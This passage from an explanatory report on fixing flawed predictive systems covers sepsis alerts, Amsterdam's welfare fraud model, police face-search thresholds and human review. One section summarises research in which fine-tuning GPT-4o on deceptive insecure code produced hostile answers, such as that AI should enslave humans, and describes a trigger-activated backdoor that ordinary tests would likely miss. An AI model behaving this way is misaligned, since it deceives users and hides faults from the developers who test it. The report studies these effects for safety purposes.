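The rows are only roughly comparable because they use different thresholds and the 2021 test also defined sepsis differently. Wong and colleagues provide the fairest comparison because they ran both versions on the same patients. On those patients, the old version had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84, and when set to catch 60% of cases like the new one, only 7% to 14% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The new version did better at every site. Its results exclude patients with sepsis who had no blood count in their first hour, because the model can't score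 them reliably. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan.

It is harder to tell how much the local data contributed. Epic changed the label, the type of model and the training data at the same time, and none of the three 2026 studies compared models with and without local training on the same patients. The model without local training had an AUC within the range of the locally trained ones. Local training also did not give the hospitals a common threshold. To catch 60% of cases, the four systems in the study by Wong and colleagues needed cutoffs ranging from 14 to 37 out of 100.

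These AUCs also overstate the model's performance in practice, because they use the highest score from a whole stay or from the hours before sepsis, while a nurse sees each alert as it comes. When Tuttle and colleagues judged every prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for each true one. Dutta and colleagues got an AUC of 0.84 for the same eight-hour window with a locally trained model. Local training may explain the higher AUC, but the two teams also studied different hospitals and calculated the AUC differently.

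None of these studies shows that the new version saves lives. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations used it and more than 100 still used the first version.

### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam tried to fix a different fault, a model that wrongly flagged some groups more than others. The city began designing the model, Smart Check, in 2019 to decide which welfare applications its investigators should examine, a choice usually made by a caseworker. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, and that more than half of their investigations of applications find nothing wrong. The city wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them finding real errors.

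The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out nationality, sex and age. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The city measured fairness by the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the code and had the city run its tests on the real data. The first trial used applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the applications the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were 30% more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The model also wrongly flagged men more often than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged women and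 Dutch applicants more often.

The developers then reweighted the training data by nationality and by the result of the past investigation.

| Applicant's nationality | Application worth investigating | Application not worth investigating |
|---|---|---|
| Western | Higher weight | Lower weight |
| Non-Western | Lower weight | Higher weight |

Weighting the data made errors appear rarer among non-Western applicants, and more common among Western ones, than they were in the records. Training therefore lowered the scores for characteristics common among non-Western applicants, even though nationality was not an input. When the city tested the new model, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same share of false positives.

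Reweighting widened other gaps. When the original model flagged Dutch applicants, it was wrong 40% of the time, compared with 33% for non-Dutch applicants, and reweighting increased that difference. Reweighting also made the model less fair to full-time parents, whom it already wrongly flagged more often than other people. The city had not checked for that. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that reweighting by migration background could leave combinations such as migrant women unprotected. The Participation Council, a committee that included benefit recipients, had asked the city in March 2022 to abandon the experiment.

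The city went ahead with a live pilot in 2023. Lighthouse Reports dates it from June to August, while the city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register dates it from April to July. The model screened nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. It now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. The number of investigations rose, but those prompted by the model were hardly more likely to uncover a problem than those started by caseworkers.

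A low threshold probably explains the extra investigations. More than half of the applications in the training data were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of the people they screened. Lighthouse Reports notes that the city could have raised the threshold, but that the reversed bias is harder to explain. Overcorrection might explain the result on nationality, but it does not readily explain the result on sex, which was not used in the weighting.

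Chance may also have played a part. Suppose, for illustration, that the model wrongly flagged 100 of 800 men and 122 of 800 women, a rate 22% higher for women. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least that large in either direction would still occur about one time in nine. A short pilot can therefore provide little evidence either that the true rates differ or that they are equal. The same caution applies to the earlier test that seemed to show the fix had worked.

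In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The project manager had wanted about 12 more months of testing, but the team could not rule out that the model discriminated. The city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants. It went back to relying on its caseworkers, even though its own analysis had found that their decisions were biased against women and Dutch applicants.

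Hilde Weerts, a fairness researcher interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, argues for dealing with the causes of discrimination instead of applying "some optimization on top". Smart Check partly supports her point, because its labels came from investigators' past judgments, which the city admitted were open to interpretation. Reweighting changed how much each judgment counted but could not correct any that were wrong.

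### When a model's own use changes the data

Retraining can also fail because the model worked. If an alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics in time to prevent sepsis, the hospital's records show a high score followed by no sepsis, as they would for a false alarm.

Suppose 100 patients have the same worrying test results, and 40 of them would develop sepsis without treatment. The model correctly estimates their risk at 40%, doctors treat them all, and only 10 develop sepsis. A model retrained on those records would put the risk at 10%. If the alert threshold is 20%, the next 100 such patients trigger no alert, and if doctors rely on the alerts, 40 of them develop sepsis. Retraining on the new records would raise the estimate to 40% again, but only after 30 preventable cases.

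*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, by Vaid and colleagues (2023), simulated this problem using 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. The researchers varied how often doctors followed the predictions and how well the treatment worked. They held sensitivity at 90% and measured the drop in specificity, which leads to more false alarms.

| Scenario | Result |
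|---|---|
| Hospital retrains a model that predicts death, after using it | Loses 9% to 39% of specificity after one retraining |
| Hospital builds a model that predicts death, after using one that predicts kidney injury | New model loses 8% to 15% of specificity |
| Hospital uses both models at once | Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

In the second scenario, the new model had never influenced anyone's care, but its training data was still distorted because doctors who acted on the kidney warnings had also prevented some deaths. Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every case. Their figures come from simulated treatment and simple yes-or-no models, so they show that the damage can be large but don't measure its size in a working hospital.

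Feedback can also make a model look better than it is. *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review from 2026, gives the example of a model that predicts a high chance of death. Doctors offer comfort care instead of life-saving treatment, the patient dies, and the prediction appears correct. Wong and colleagues worry about a milder form of this in their own results. The Sepsis-3 definition counts a patient as having a suspected infection only if doctors order cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts those orders can help produce the label it predicted. They found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new model was introduced, which suggests the effect was small.

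Falling accuracy is hard to interpret. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model may be helping patients even if it ranks them less well after its release, and may be harming them even if it stays accurate. A hospital that automatically retrains whenever accuracy falls could therefore undo a model's benefit to patients.

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) suggests keeping a hold-out set, a group of patients whose care the score does not influence. Their records still show what happens without the model, but these patients go without its help, which is hard to justify if the alerts save lives. The paper's other options are controlled interventions and more complex models that account for the effect of treatment.

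Such models need data on which patients the score affected. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* quotes Vaid calling on hospitals to track these patients. The researchers also want developers to simulate their updating plan at each site before using it, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). Recording who saw each score and what they did next seems the best first step, because it places no burden on patients and most other remedies depend on it.

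Feedback matters less when a prediction does not change the outcome. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model that forecasts which emergency patients will need a bed. Preparing a bed for someone should have little effect on whether they need it. The researchers trained the model on data from 2016 and 2017 and ran it on the next six years of records. Its average AUC was 0.875 without retraining and 0.893 with retraining every six months. Retraining every three months brought no further gain, with an average AUC of 0.892.

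### Side effects of fine-tuning language models

Fine-tuning a chatbot on one task can change its behaviour on others, because a large language model uses the same adjustable numbers for every subject.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes and not telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. In the version published in *Nature* in 2026, the rate reached 50% in some cases. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for unsafe code for a computer security class. The code was equally bad in both sets of examples, so the cause was probably the deception implied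 in the first set.

The damage can be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. But a developer has to notice the problem first, and a developer who fine-tunes a model for programming may test only its programming. Betley and colleagues also trained a model that gave misaligned answers only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. Ordinary tests, even broad ones, would probably have missed the problem.

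### Approving retraining in advance

Regulators need to check that a retrained medical device is still safe, but a full review of every update would delay repairs. In the United States, a significant change to a device normally requires a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A 2022 change in the law allows the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without another submission.

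In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks for three things in a manufacturer's plan for updating an AI device. The manufacturer describes the specific changes it intends to make. It sets out a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each update, including the results the new version must achieve. It also assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and how it will control those risks. The plan can cover one update for all users or separate versions fitted to different sites.

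The maker of a hip-fracture detector, for example, might plan to retrain it on films from new types of x-ray machine. The protocol could require the new version to catch at least as many fractures as the old one, both overall and in older patients, on films not used in training. If the new version failed this test, the maker would not release it. The changes must also keep the device within its intended use, so the maker could not use the plan to start selling it for detecting broken wrists.

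A plan of this kind depends on the quality of its test data. A retrained sepsis model could meet every requirement and still be worse for patients if the test records came from wards where earlier alerts had already prevented some of the illness.

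## Can the same scores be made safer by changing what they trigger?

A hospital or police force that runs someone else's model usually cannot retrain it, but it often controls what happens at each score. It can move the threshold, sort scores into a few categories, leave uncertain cases to staff, or change the action that a high score triggers. These changes are quick and easy to undo. They don't make the model better at telling cases apart, so a change that reduces one kind of error usually increases another or gives someone else more work.

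### Setting a threshold from the cost of each error

Suppose a score is calibrated, so that 20% of the patients who score 0.2 turn out to be ill. Let p be a patient's score, cFP the cost of a false positive and cFN the cost of a false negative, each compared with handling the same patient correctly. Flagging the patient is a mistake only if they are well, which has a probability of 1 − p, so the expected cost of flagging is (1 − p)cFP. Not flagging is a mistake only if they are ill, so its expected cost is p × cFN. Flagging costs no more than not flagging when

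(1 − p)cFP ≤ p × cFN

which rearranges to

p ≥ cFP / (cFP + cFN)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, cFP is 1 and cFN is 9, and the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.10.

| Risk of illness | Expected cost of flagging | Expected cost of not flagging | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.45 | Do not flag |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.90 | Equal |
| 20% | 0.80 | 1.80 | Flag |

Of every ten patients with a risk of exactly 10%, one is ill and nine are well. Flagging all ten prevents one miss but causes nine false alarms, which together do as much harm as the miss would have done.

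By the same rule, a threshold of t is right only if a miss is (1 − t)/t times as bad as a false alarm. A threshold of 0.5, a common default in software, is therefore right only if the two errors are equally bad, which few doctors would accept for sepsis.

The rule fails if the score is not a true probability. The hip-fracture detector's scores clearly were not, since the threshold that suited Adelaide was far too high for Stanford. A hospital can instead count the errors at several thresholds on its own cases and choose the threshold with the least total harm. At Stanford, the detector missed ten fractures at a threshold of 0.62, but at 0.0001 it missed about one and raised about five false alarms. If a miss does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the lower threshold reduces the total harm from the equivalent of at least 90 false alarms to about 14.

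People will often disagree about how harmful each kind of error is. The payments company in the Ethical Matrix example might consider a missed fraud nine times as bad as a blocked payment, which gives a threshold of 0.10. A customer who cannot buy food because their account is frozen might reverse the ratio, which gives 0.90. The formula converts either ratio into a threshold, but somebody still has to decide whose harms count. The harm from an error can also change with the threshold. A nurse who gets 24 false alerts for each true one may start ignoring them all, so each further false alert does more harm than the last.

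### Sorting scores into categories

Some systems replace the score with a category such as "low", "medium" or "high", and the organisation sets an action for each. The hospital that used the cost algorithm did this, with a high cutoff for automatic referral and a lower one for a doctor's review. A review costs much less than a place on the programme, which justifies the lower cutoff. Each boundary between categories is a separate cutoff, so the organisation has to weigh the consequences of setting each one too high or too low.

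Categories are easier to act on than numbers, but they hide differences. If "medium" covers risks from 10% to 30%, patients at 11% and 29% get the same treatment, but a patient at 31% may get very different treatment. A label can also sound more certain than the number behind it. Only 12% of the patients whom Epic's first sepsis model would have flagged at Michigan had sepsis, and a doctor might not guess that from the words "high risk". Printing the observed rate next to the label would take almost no effort.

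Sorting scores into categories also leaves the order of cases unchanged, so it could not have corrected the cost algorithm's ranking of Black patients.

### Declining to answer

A system can also give no answer when a case is close, and pass it to a person or order another test. Suppose this costs d, which includes both the staff time and the mistakes that staff will still make. Declining is the cheapest choice when d is lower than both p × cFN and (1 − p)cFP, which is the case when

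d/cFN < p < 1 − d/cFP

If a false alarm had a weight of 1, a miss 9 and a referral 0.45, the system would clear patients with scores below 5%, flag those above 55% and refer the rest. If a referral had a weight of 0.9 or more, referring a patient would never be better than both clearing and flagging them.

A system's coverage is the share of cases it answers. Declining to answer the hardest cases raises accuracy on the rest. In this invented example of 1,000 cases with calibrated scores, the system predicts the more likely outcome, so it is wrong on 2% of the cases that score 0.02 and half of those that score 0.5.

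| Score | Cases | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 500 | 10 |
| 0.20 | 200 | 40 |
| 0.50 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.80 | 100 | 20 |
| 0.98 | 100 | 2 |

| Scores on which the system declines | Coverage | Errors | Accuracy on answered cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 122 | 87.8% |
| 0.50 | 90% | 72 | 92.0% |
| 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80 | 60% | 12 | 98.0% |

A vendor could advertise the system in the last row as 98% accurate, but staff would have to handle the 400 cases it declines. The system would have made 110 errors on those cases, an accuracy of 72.5%. If staff are right 80% of the time, they make 80 errors, and total errors fall from 122 to 92. If they are right only 70% of the time, they make 120 errors, and the total rises to 132. The hospital therefore needs to measure how accurate its staff are on the declined cases, which are harder than average.

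Declining can also be unfair. If a model's predictions are less certain for one group because its training data included few of its members, more people in that group will wait for a human decision. A rule that declines only borderline scores will also miss errors made with high confidence. A rule based on the type of case, like the hip detector's exclusion of metal implants, does not depend on the score.

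### Searching the Police National Database

In a face search, the score threshold determines whether the system returns any matches. UK police use the Police National Database (PND) to identify people in pictures from sources such as CCTV, phones and doorbell cameras. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test of the system, police run around 25,000 searches a month. The software compares the face in the picture with about 19 million photos of people police have detained, gives each comparison a similarity score, and returns the best matches above the threshold. A trained operator and then an investigating officer review these matches, and the rules require other evidence before anyone acts on one.

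The search should find the person in the picture if they are in the database. If they are not, anyone it returns is a false lead. Someone who resembles the person in the picture may then become a suspect because police once took their photo.

The Home Office, the government department responsible for policing, asked the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute, to test the software, version 5.5 of a Cognitec product. The full results are in NPL's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). Researchers used photos of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, and a database of about 180,000 images. They ran 3,513 searches for people in the database and 3,914 for people who were not. With no threshold, the right person came first in all but three searches for people in the database, but every search for someone outside it would have returned a wrong face. A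 threshold removes many of those false leads, but also some true matches.

| Threshold | True matches per 1,000 searches for people in the database | False leads per 1,000 searches for people not in it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 998 | 326 |
| 0.75 | 995 | 131 |
| 0.80 | 990 | 27 |
| 0.85 | 974 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 919 | 0 |

Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 removes 299 false leads and loses only eight true matches. Raising it to 0.85 removes another 25 false leads and loses 16 more true matches. Raising it again to 0.90 removes only two more false leads and loses another 55 true matches. On these photos, 0.85 looks like a sensible compromise unless a missed match is much worse than a false lead.

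The average combines groups with very different false positive rates. At a threshold of 0.80, the rate was 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. Those rates mean 55, 40 and 0.4 false leads per 1,000 searches for people who are not in the database.

| Person in the picture | False leads per 1,000 searches at 0.80 | True matches per 1,000 searches at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
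| Black women | 99 | 901 |
| Black men | 4 | 830 |
| Asian women | 30 | 969 |
| Asian men | 53 | 990 |
| White women | 1 | 921 |
| White men | 0 | 905 |

At a score threshold of 0.90, the test produced no false leads, but the search missed people in some groups more often than in others. It found 97.9% of Asian people who were in the database, 91.3% of white people and 86.9% of Black people. National Physical Laboratory researchers say a false match does not directly affect the unknown person in the picture. A missed match may benefit a suspect, though not the victim of the crime.

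The same score is also more likely to produce a false lead for some groups than for others. If half the people police search for are in the database, about one in 11 leads for Black women would be false at 0.80, compared with about one in 1,000 for white women. An officer who sees two candidates with the same similarity score cannot tell from the score whether one is more likely to be a false lead.

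The exact ratio between groups is uncertain because the false positive rate for white people probably comes from a single false lead in some 1,600 searches, but the gap is far too large to be chance. The test photos were mostly sharp and well posed, unlike many CCTV stills. The real database is also about 100 times larger than the test one, so each search has far more chances to find a lookalike, and the false positive rate at the same threshold could be much higher. The test database held equal numbers of photos of Asian, Black and white people. The real one is unlikely to, and the mix affects how often searches for people in each group find a lookalike.

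### The raised threshold and its reversal

Police chiefs learned of the problem in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, a joint investigation by Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, traces their response through internal documents. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates UK forces, ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the NPCC reversed the change the following month.

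In its documents, the NPCC acknowledged that the higher threshold had reduced bias by race, age and sex but said it had badly hurt "operational effectiveness". Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave results of little use. In terms of the cost formula, the police were treating a missed match as much worse than a false lead. This is not absurd, because an officer can often rule out a false lead by looking at two photos, while a missed match may leave a violent offender free. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. Policing minister Sarah Jones also praised the technology, calling it "the biggest breakthrough for catching criminals since DNA matching", according to Quinn in *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias*.

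Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of facial recognition at London's Metropolitan Police, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights" and that false matches also waste police time. The APCC, the association of elected police and crime commissioners, said there was no evidence of harm in any individual case but attributed this more to "luck" than design. Nobody knows how many people police have questioned after a false match, so the lack of reported wrongful arrests is weak evidence that false matches are harmless.

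The two sides disagree about whether the lost matches were correct. With the higher threshold, 420 of every 1,000 searches no longer returned a potential match, and 140 still did. If that threshold was 0.90 and the test results held in practice, all 140 matches would be correct. At that setting the system finds 91.9% of the people who are in the database, so about 152 of the people searched for would have been in it. The old threshold could then have found at most 12 more of them, and the other 408 lost matches would have been false.

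But real pictures are worse than the test photos. A blurred image of the right man may score below a strict threshold, so police may have lost many more true matches than this. To find out, forces would need to record how many leads at each threshold turned out to be the right person. The figures in the NPCC documents are instead counts of potential matches, which can also rise when the system makes more errors.

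The NPCC also had options between the two settings. A miss matters more in a murder case than in a shoplifting case, so the same formula would justify a lower threshold for murder. Forces could also have kept the weaker matches in a separate category and required stronger evidence before acting on them. Part of the trade-off came from old software. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that version 5.5 dates from 2020 and that Cognitec has since released several upgrades. In US government tests, the false match rate for West African women aged 65 and over, the group with the most errors, fell from 1.9% for a 2018 version of Cognitec's software to 0.5% for one submitted in 2024.

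The Home Office published the test results on 4 December 2025. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had learned of the bias only the week before. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called this disappointing because her office regularly dealt with the Home Office and the police. Because it learned so late, the regulator also had no chance to question the reversal when it happened.

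Neither the Home Office nor the NPCC would tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold police were using. But the Home Office says the police setting returns over 99% of true matches. In the laboratory's results, only thresholds of about 0.80 or lower do that, so police were probably using a setting at which the differences between groups were large. Later figures also suggest this. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, cites the police inspectorate's count of 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026. Of these, 74% returned at least one possible match, an even larger share than before the threshold rose.

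### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office's longer-term remedy is a new algorithm from another company, Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used the same volunteers and similar searches. The highest score for the wrong person was 3,051, and the lowest score for the right person was 3,981. With any threshold between those scores, the algorithm found everyone who was in the database and returned no false leads, so its accuracy did not differ between groups.

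Replacing the algorithm is a better remedy than moving the old threshold because the new one separates correct matches from incorrect ones more clearly, but its results still depend on the threshold. At a threshold of 7,727, it found 95.3% of Black men who were in the database but only 90.2% of Black women. At 2,010, it returned false leads in 9.1% of searches for Black women and 3.2% of those for white women, although the differences by ethnicity at that setting were small enough that they could be due to chance. A Home Office spokesperson said the algorithm had "no statistically significant bias", which is true only at some settings.

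The gap between the scores of true and false matches may also narrow in use. Poor pictures tend to lower the scores of true matches, and a database of 19 million faces will contain closer lookalikes than one of 180,000. Police therefore cannot assume that a threshold of 3,500, in the middle of the perfect range, will be perfect on real cases. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test says officials will base the settings on the laboratory's results and other evidence, and will monitor accuracy and fairness in use. It leaves later changes to the police as a matter of operational policy. A force that wants more leads could therefore press for a lower threshold again.

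Thresholds also do not carry over from one algorithm to another, because the same score may correspond to a very different error rate. Essex Police, which uses live facial recognition to scan passers-by, said it would set its threshold at 0.6 or above to keep false positive rates fair. According to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex police trial*, the campaign group Big Brother Watch pointed out that this figure came from tests of NEC's software, while Essex used Corsight's.

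The Home Office planned to begin operational tests of the Idemia algorithm in early 2026 and expected it to enter service that year. It is unclear whether it has done so. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports on a November 2026 inspection that mainly examined how officers use matches. The inspection found that the algorithm in use was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, which suggests police were using the old algorithm during at least part of the inspection. The government promised a new law and an independent oversight body the same month, in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026).

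### Attaching help to a high score

The harm a false positive does depends on what a flag leads to. If a court detains everyone who scores above a threshold, someone flagged wrongly can lose their job or home. If it instead sends them a reminder of their court date, a false positive does almost no harm, so the formula gives a threshold close to zero and the court may as well remind everyone.

*Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court* (Fishbane, Ouss and Shah, 2020) reports a trial in New York City that randomly assigned people with summonses for minor offences to receive text reminders or none. The reminders cut missed court dates by 21%. They did not depend on a risk score, so no one missed out because a model had underestimated their risk. A court that uses a score to predict missed appearances should probably try reminders before detaining anyone, since some of the people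 it would have detained may only need a text.

A score is more useful when the help is expensive. Chicago tried both policing and supporting people at high risk of gun violence. In 2013 its police department gave local commanders a list of the 426 people a model rated at highest risk. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) found that people on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed than similar people not on it. They were more likely to be arrested for a shooting, perhaps because police used the list to look for suspects.

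A later programme, READI Chicago, offered men at high risk of gun violence an 18-month job with cognitive behavioural therapy. Some were referred by a different predictive model, and others by outreach workers or on release from custody. Bhatt, Heller and colleagues (2024) tested the programme in a randomised trial of 2,456 men, reported in *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence*. The men were in real danger, with 11 shooting and homicide victimisations for every 100 men in the control group over 20 months. About 55% of the men offered a place started the programme.

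The main measure, an index of serious violence, showed no statistically significant change. Arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 65%, but after adjustment for the number of outcomes tested, this could have been chance. Results were much better among men referred by outreach workers, whose arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 79% and who were victims 43% less often. Most of this improvement came from the referred men whom the model also rated as high risk.

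The trial suggests that a score can help direct support, but that the model alone did not find the men who would benefit most. Outreach workers may have known who was ready to accept a job, which a model would not learn if it was trained to predict violence rather than whom the programme would help.

Replacing a penalty with help also changes whom the model's errors harm. If flagged people are investigated, the errors harm those wrongly flagged, but if they are given a job or extra medical care, the errors harm those wrongly left out, such as the Black patients whom the cost algorithm ranked too low. People who are left out may never find out, because nobody contacts them.

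## Does requiring human review make a risky algorithm acceptable?

Organisations often keep a faulty algorithm in use by requiring a person to check its outputs before anyone acts on them. The outputs become advice, and the reviewer is supposed to follow the correct ones and reject the wrong ones. The argument for this is that people and software make different mistakes. A reviewer may know something about a case that isn't in any of the hundreds of records that software can go through without tiring.

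Reviewers also make mistakes, and sometimes overturn an output that was right. Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, c the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and w the share of right outputs that the reviewer overturns. If each output is a simple yes or no, the error rate after review is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

Suppose a system gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong.

| Wrong outputs corrected | Right outputs overturned | Errors left per 1,000 cases |
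|---|---|---|
| No review | No review | 50 |
| 60% | 2% | 39 |
| 60% | 4% | 58 |
| 30% | 2% | 54 |

Review reduces the number of errors only when c/w is greater than (1 − e)/e, which is 19 in this example. A reviewer who corrects 60% of the errors will therefore add more errors than they remove if they overturn more than about 3% of the right outputs. If the system were wrong half the time, the reviewer would only need to overturn wrong outputs more often than right ones. Review is therefore easiest to justify for outputs that are often wrong, such as the borderline cases a system declines to answer. When one kind of error does more harm than the other, the calculation has to give it more weight, as when setting a threshold.

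### What a reviewer needs

To catch a model's errors, reviewers need information that the model lacks, because someone with only the model's inputs can do little more than repeat its work. They also need enough time to use that information and the authority to disagree. The error must also be one that a person can recognize. A doctor can often tell that a model's reading of an x-ray is wrong, but nobody can tell by looking at a child whether a prediction about the next two years is wrong.

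*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two opposite ways reviewers fail. In automation bias, people follow a recommendation despite available information that it is wrong, or miss a problem because the system did not flag it. Complex tasks and time pressure make this bias worse, while being accountable to others for a decision reduces it. In algorithm aversion, people stop using a tool after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is more accurate than they are. Researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis and aircraft cockpits, and algorithm aversion in forecasts of human behavior.

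Wrong matches in face searches are hard for reviewers to catch because the software picks out the faces in the police database that most resemble the one in the picture. A wrong match is therefore a lookalike, and the reviewer has to judge it from the same two photos the software used, one of which is often blurred. Other evidence, such as where the suspect was at the time, is more useful because it doesn't depend on the resemblance.

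### The 2026 inspection of UK police

The Home Office has relied on human review to answer concerns about bias in these searches. In *Police*, a written answer to Parliament in January 2026, policing minister Sarah Jones said the required checks by a trained operator and an investigating officer had "always been in place" to reduce the risk of police investigating the wrong person.

That November, His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services, which inspects the police in England and Wales, published its findings on how police forces and the National Crime Agency search for faces in existing images. According to Bot Mutiny, the inspectors wrote that some investigators "didn't know that RFR [retrospective facial recognition] results were intelligence rather than evidence". Intelligence can suggest whom to investigate, but officers need further evidence before they arrest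 anyone.

Some investigators did not look for enough supporting evidence before acting on a match. In a few cases, officers relied so heavily on the match that they acted inappropriately. Users also searched with unsuitable pictures, including some that were blurred or showed several faces. CaraComp adds that police did not always log their searches, so someone could become a suspect with no record of why.

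The inspectors called for a clearer legal framework, stronger national standards and better oversight. Their findings contradict the idea that the required checks reliably protect people. An officer who thinks a match is evidence may see no reason to look for more evidence. The findings do not show that review usually fails, because "some investigators" and "a small number of cases" do not give a failure rate.

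The volume of searches makes careful checking harder. In the year to March 2026, about 216,000 police searches returned at least one possible match to review, or nearly 600 a day. Scotland's figures suggest that reviewers may have to reject most of the possible matches they see. According to a review on the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's website, almost 98% of searches in Scotland produced no match or lead, although Scottish police may count matches and leads differently.

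A second reviewer helps less if they tend to miss the same errors as the first. If an operator and an investigator each miss 20% of false leads, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% get past both. But if the investigator trusts the operator and barely looks, nearly 20% do. Even when both are careful, the figure is probably well above 4%, because they are likely to find the same lookalikes convincing.

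Good review would also leave the software's bias in place. If reviewers rejected 90% of the false leads that the laboratory test produced at a threshold of 0.80, false leads per 1,000 searches would fall from 99 to about ten for Black women, and from about one to 0.1 for white women. Far fewer people would come under suspicion, but Black women would still be about 100 times as likely as white women to be wrongly suspected.

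The data protection regulator also found problems when it audited five police forces' use of facial recognition. The forces complied with data protection law less well in retrospective searches than in live scanning, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. Even when a check is required, police may not do it. In New York, they skipped a supervisor's check on about 8,700 of some 26,000 face searches, CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026) reports.

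### Overrides at a child welfare hotline

Some of the best evidence in favour of review comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff on the county's child welfare hotline decide whether to investigate each report of possible abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses public records to estimate how likely a child is to be taken into care or reported again. The tool shows a score from 1 to 20 and flags the cases where the estimated risk of the child being taken into care is highest. Staff need a supervisor's approval to leave a flagged case uninvestigated.

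The county later found that the tool had miscalculated some scores, partly because database queries returned zeros in place of parts of a family's history. It disclosed the fault, which let De-Arteaga and colleagues study how staff responded to wrong scores. Deliberately giving staff wrong scores in an experiment would have been unethical. The researchers recalculated the scores and examined decisions on 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's launch.

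| Reports | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All flagged reports | 66% |
| Reports that were flagged but should not have been | 57% |
| Score shown as 11 to 15, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Score shown as 11 to 15, correct score the same or lower | About 30% |

Staff were much better at catching scores that were too low than flags that were wrong. When the tool understated the risk, they investigated about twice as often as in other cases with similar scores. They also seem to have chosen well, because social workers opened a case after more than half of those investigations, compared with 15% of investigations in the other cases. But staff investigated most of the wrongly flagged families. They turned down 43% of wrong flags, only somewhat more than the 34% of flags they turned down overall.

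Staff also took the tool into account. Before its launch, they investigated 58% of the reports that would have deserved a flag. Afterwards, they investigated 71% of such reports, while still investigating around 45% of all reports.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why review worked here. Staff heard the call and could look up the family's records, including history the tool had wrongly read as zero. They had also learned to judge cases before the tool existed, and people hired later may not have that experience. The tool showed a score without an explanation. The researchers think showing its inputs might have helped staff notice the fault, but might also have discouraged them from checking the original records.

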